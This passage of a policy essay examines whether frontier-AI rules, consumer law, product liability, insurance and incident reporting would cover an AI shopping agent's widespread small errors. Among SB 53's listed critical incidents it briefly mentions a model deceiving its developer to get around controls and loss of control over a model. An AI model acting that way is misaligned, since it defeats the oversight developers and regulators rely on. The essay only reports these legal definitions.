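The shopping agent falls outside this definition for several reasons. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The agent's losses total 2% of $1 billion, and it would take more than five million $200 losses to exceed $1 billion. The losses also come from separate incidents, although a court might treat a single bad update as one incident. Theft generally requires intent, which is missing when an agent simply misreads a request.

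| Instrument | What counts as high stakes | Does reach count? | Would it cover the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Harm that threatens or destabilises the world | Only reliance and access that could lead to global catastrophe | No |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Only as part of a severe harm | No |
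| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities with a significant effect on the EU market | Yes, as business users and end-users | Possibly the model, but not because of the losses |
| California's SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion, in one incident | No | No |

The agreement between these rules is weaker evidence than it looks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for both laws, so lawmakers did not arrive at a focus on catastrophe independently. The companies have since adapted to the laws. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit both the Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The framework defines systemic risk as including "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", a phrase much closer to California's wording than to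 the AI Act's.

### Which ordinary laws would apply?

Consumer law fits the $20 million case better. In the US, the FTC can act against an unfair business practice if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Under the agency's 1980 policy statement, an injury can be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people". This is a test of reach, and it applies regardless of how capable the product's model is or whether the product uses AI.

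The FTC used this power in 2014, when it accused Apple and Google of letting children buy things inside apps without their parents' consent. Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million and Google at least $19 million. Many of the purchases were small, and the software worked as designed. An agent that spends a user's money without asking creates much the same problem.

A case against the agent's developer would still be uncertain. If users had approved the wrong orders, the developer could argue that they might have avoided the loss by reading the screen. The FTC would also need another way to recover the money, because in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of seeking refunds directly in court. Users could sue, but few would go to court over $200, and many companies' terms bar customers from suing as a group.

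Consumer organisations in the EU can sue on behalf of many people at once. The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, make manufacturers pay for injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, but not for purely financial losses. A user whose agent deleted the family photos might therefore have a claim, while one whose agent bought the wrong heater would have to rely on other consumer law.

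It can also be hard to establish who was at fault. In a Microsoft-funded study, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out that several parties each hold part of the knowledge about an agent. The model's developer knows its limitations but not how people will use it. The company that adapts it into a product is often smaller and has less technical skill. The user knows what the task is for but may not know about faults the other two have already found. Legal responsibility usually depends on what somebody could have foreseen, so each party can argue that another was better placed to prevent the mistake.

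Reed and colleagues would keep the organisation using the agent primarily responsible, but also hold the developer and others accountable for the risks they create. They write about regulated organisations such as banks. A person who asks an agent to buy a heater is in a weaker position because they have no compliance department to question the supplier.

### How would an insurer treat the same losses?

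An insurer has to estimate how much it might pay out, so it can't consider capability alone. The report by Trout and colleagues sets out how insurers could cover AI agents. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which specialises in insurance for AI agents. Other authors work for the insurers QBE and Generali or the brokers Aon and Tysers, one works for Anthropic, and one works for OpenAI. These authors have a commercial reason to argue that agents need insurance and are safe enough to insure.

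Most of the risk from agents is currently in what insurers call silent coverage. Businesses have policies for cyberattacks, professional mistakes and general liability, and many neither mention AI nor exclude it. An insurer may therefore have to pay for an agent's mistakes without having charged for them. Trout and colleagues suspect that insurers underestimate the problem. In one survey, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

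The developer's silent coverage would pay in the $20 million case only if users made claims, and many probably would absorb the loss from a mistaken purchase instead. If they did claim, the payout would depend on how the policy counts losses. Suppose it has a $50,000 deductible for each claim, which the developer pays, and a limit of $10 million.

| How the policy counts the losses | Developer pays | Insurer pays |
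|---|---|---|
| 100,000 separate claims of $200 | $20 million | $0 |
| One claim for $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |

Insurers use aggregation clauses to decide when several losses count as one. A clause might group all losses with the same cause. That would clearly include 100,000 wrong orders from one bad update, but it is much less clear whether a year of unrelated mistakes by the same model has one cause. Trout and colleagues recommend considering AI policies that specify what unites a group of losses.

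Some insurers have started to exclude AI instead. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These exclusions apply equally to an 8-billion-parameter model and to Astra. Trout and colleagues accept that exclusions may be necessary, but exclusions leave businesses without cover when they most need it. In one survey, about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their adoption of AI because of possible errors, and in another, over 90% wanted insurance designed for AI.

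Trout and colleagues themselves suggest a narrower exclusion, for accumulation risks that are currently uninsurable, such as losses from a failure at the company that provides the underlying model. Accumulation risk is the risk that one cause, such as a provider's bad update, leads to losses on many policies. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, who co-wrote the report, told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that the industry could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. A modest fault that affects many customers can therefore be worse for an insurer than a severe failure at one.

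Insurance policies written specifically for AI typically have limits in the tens of millions of dollars, so one policy could cover the whole $20 million case. If the same provider's fault did $20 million of damage at each of 1,000 companies, the total would be $20 billion, and insurers that had sold many such policies would have to pay on all of them together. Trout and colleagues think a single business could get total cover in the billions by 2030 if insurers share data and develop common standards.

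### Can insurers charge by usage?

Insurers normally base prices on past claims. Trout and colleagues argue that this works badly for agents, because the length of the tasks agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, claims from two years ago involve agents that could only complete tasks one sixty-fourth as long. They propose partly replacing claims data with performance test results, and adjusting the price for an agent's design and safeguards. Insurers would also work with model providers to track how much each customer uses AI.

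A price of this kind might look like

premium = actions × chance of a harmful error × average loss + charge for accumulation risk + insurer's costs.

If the shopping agent took a billion actions in a year, with a harmful mistake once in 10,000 actions and an expected loss of 2 cents per action, its expected losses for the year would be $20 million. If the developer's business then tripled, an insurer charging a fixed annual premium would cover $60 million in expected losses for the same money. A premium based on usage would rise automatically. The developer would also save money by making the agent more reliable, if the insurer could verify the improvement.

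Because losses also depend on access, an insurer would need to know what each agent can reach as well as how much it does. The insurer would also have to persuade model providers to share information about their customers, and those customers might object.

The developer may not need insurance against ordinary mistakes. If the 100,000 errors are independent, yearly losses will almost always be within $150,000 of $20 million, so the developer could budget for refunds and save the insurer's costs and profit. Insurance is much more useful if the agent normally causes few losses but has a small chance of causing all 100,000 in a single day. So even an insurer that charges by usage would probably help more by covering shared failures than by reducing the steady flow of small ones.

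### Why focus on capability?

Rules meant to prevent catastrophes have good reasons to focus on capability. A large company can refund $20 million, but no company could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic. In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell argued that the threat of lawsuits does too little to deter harm if those responsible could never pay for all of it. A regulator then has to require precautions in advance.

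OpenAI can also test a model's capability before release, for example by measuring whether it finds unknown security flaws, but nobody knows how many people will use a product until it is on sale. In *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI regards past releases as an important source of information about existing risks, but says that new kinds of severe harm may need safeguards even though they have never occurred. This limits how much early release can help and supports having a separate test for catastrophic capabilities.

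A rule based only on reach would cover a lot of harmless software. A spelling corrector with a billion users probably makes millions of mistakes a day, but hardly anyone would want its developer to prepare a catastrophe plan. Such a rule could also exclude a dangerous model with few users. Anthropic says it wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and safety staff who also had to work on minor errors, such as wrong shoe sizes, would have less time for risks such as pandemics.

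But Shavell also gave a reason not to leave small losses entirely to the courts. Lawsuits deter poorly when the person responsible is likely to escape them, which can happen when the harm is spread so thinly that no victim finds it worthwhile to sue. The $200 losses fit that description. On this reasoning, both extremes need some regulation in advance, though not necessarily the same rule, because a harm can be too large to compensate or too small to pursue.

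Rules based on reach are also fairly practical. Although a company can't know its future audience, it can count its current users much more easily than it can measure a model's ability to help build a weapon. The EU's Digital Services Act already imposes extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A similar rule for agents could require a developer to measure an agent's error rate before expanding from 10,000 users to a million, and again before reaching ten million.

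### Who would find out about the losses?

Ordinary law can deal with small losses only if somebody notices the pattern. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the shopping agent's users complains to a public authority. That is 100 complaints in a year, or two per US state, among the millions of reports the FTC's database receives. Some users will blame the shop or themselves rather than the agent. The agent's developer logs every order but may not be able to tell from the logs which ones users regretted.

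Current rules on reporting AI incidents would not help much. Under SB 53, a developer has to tell California's emergency services office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. There are four kinds of critical incident:

- somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this results in death or injury;
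- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

None of these includes financial losses below the catastrophic threshold, so the developer in the example would have nothing to report even if its model were large enough for SB 53 to apply.

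The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for a first report, from 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to property. A $200 loss is hardly serious harm to property, and the Act doesn't specify whether 100,000 such losses together would be. The duty doesn't apply if the Commission has not designated the model as having systemic risk.

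Under the EU's data protection law, an organisation whose agent emails customers' details to the wrong person generally has to notify the regulator within 72 hours, unless the mistake is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A private individual whose agent emails the family's holiday plans to the wrong person has no such duty.

Reporting rules for physical products can take reach into account. A US company that learns of a potentially hazardous defect in a toaster has to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours. Whether a defect is a substantial hazard depends partly on the number of defective products sold and the severity of the risk. A minor defect in a million toasters can therefore matter more than the same defect in a hundred. The law covers injuries rather than financial losses, so it would not apply to wrong orders, but lawmakers could write a similar test for those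 losses.

Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure only for severe AI incidents. For other incidents, they propose a voluntary, anonymised database at NIST, the US standards agency, modelled on the system through which pilots report safety problems to NASA. Pilots have a good reason to use that system, because the aviation regulator often waives the penalty for an accidental violation if they report it within ten days. The developer of the shopping agent would have no comparable reason to report that the agent had cost customers $20 million.
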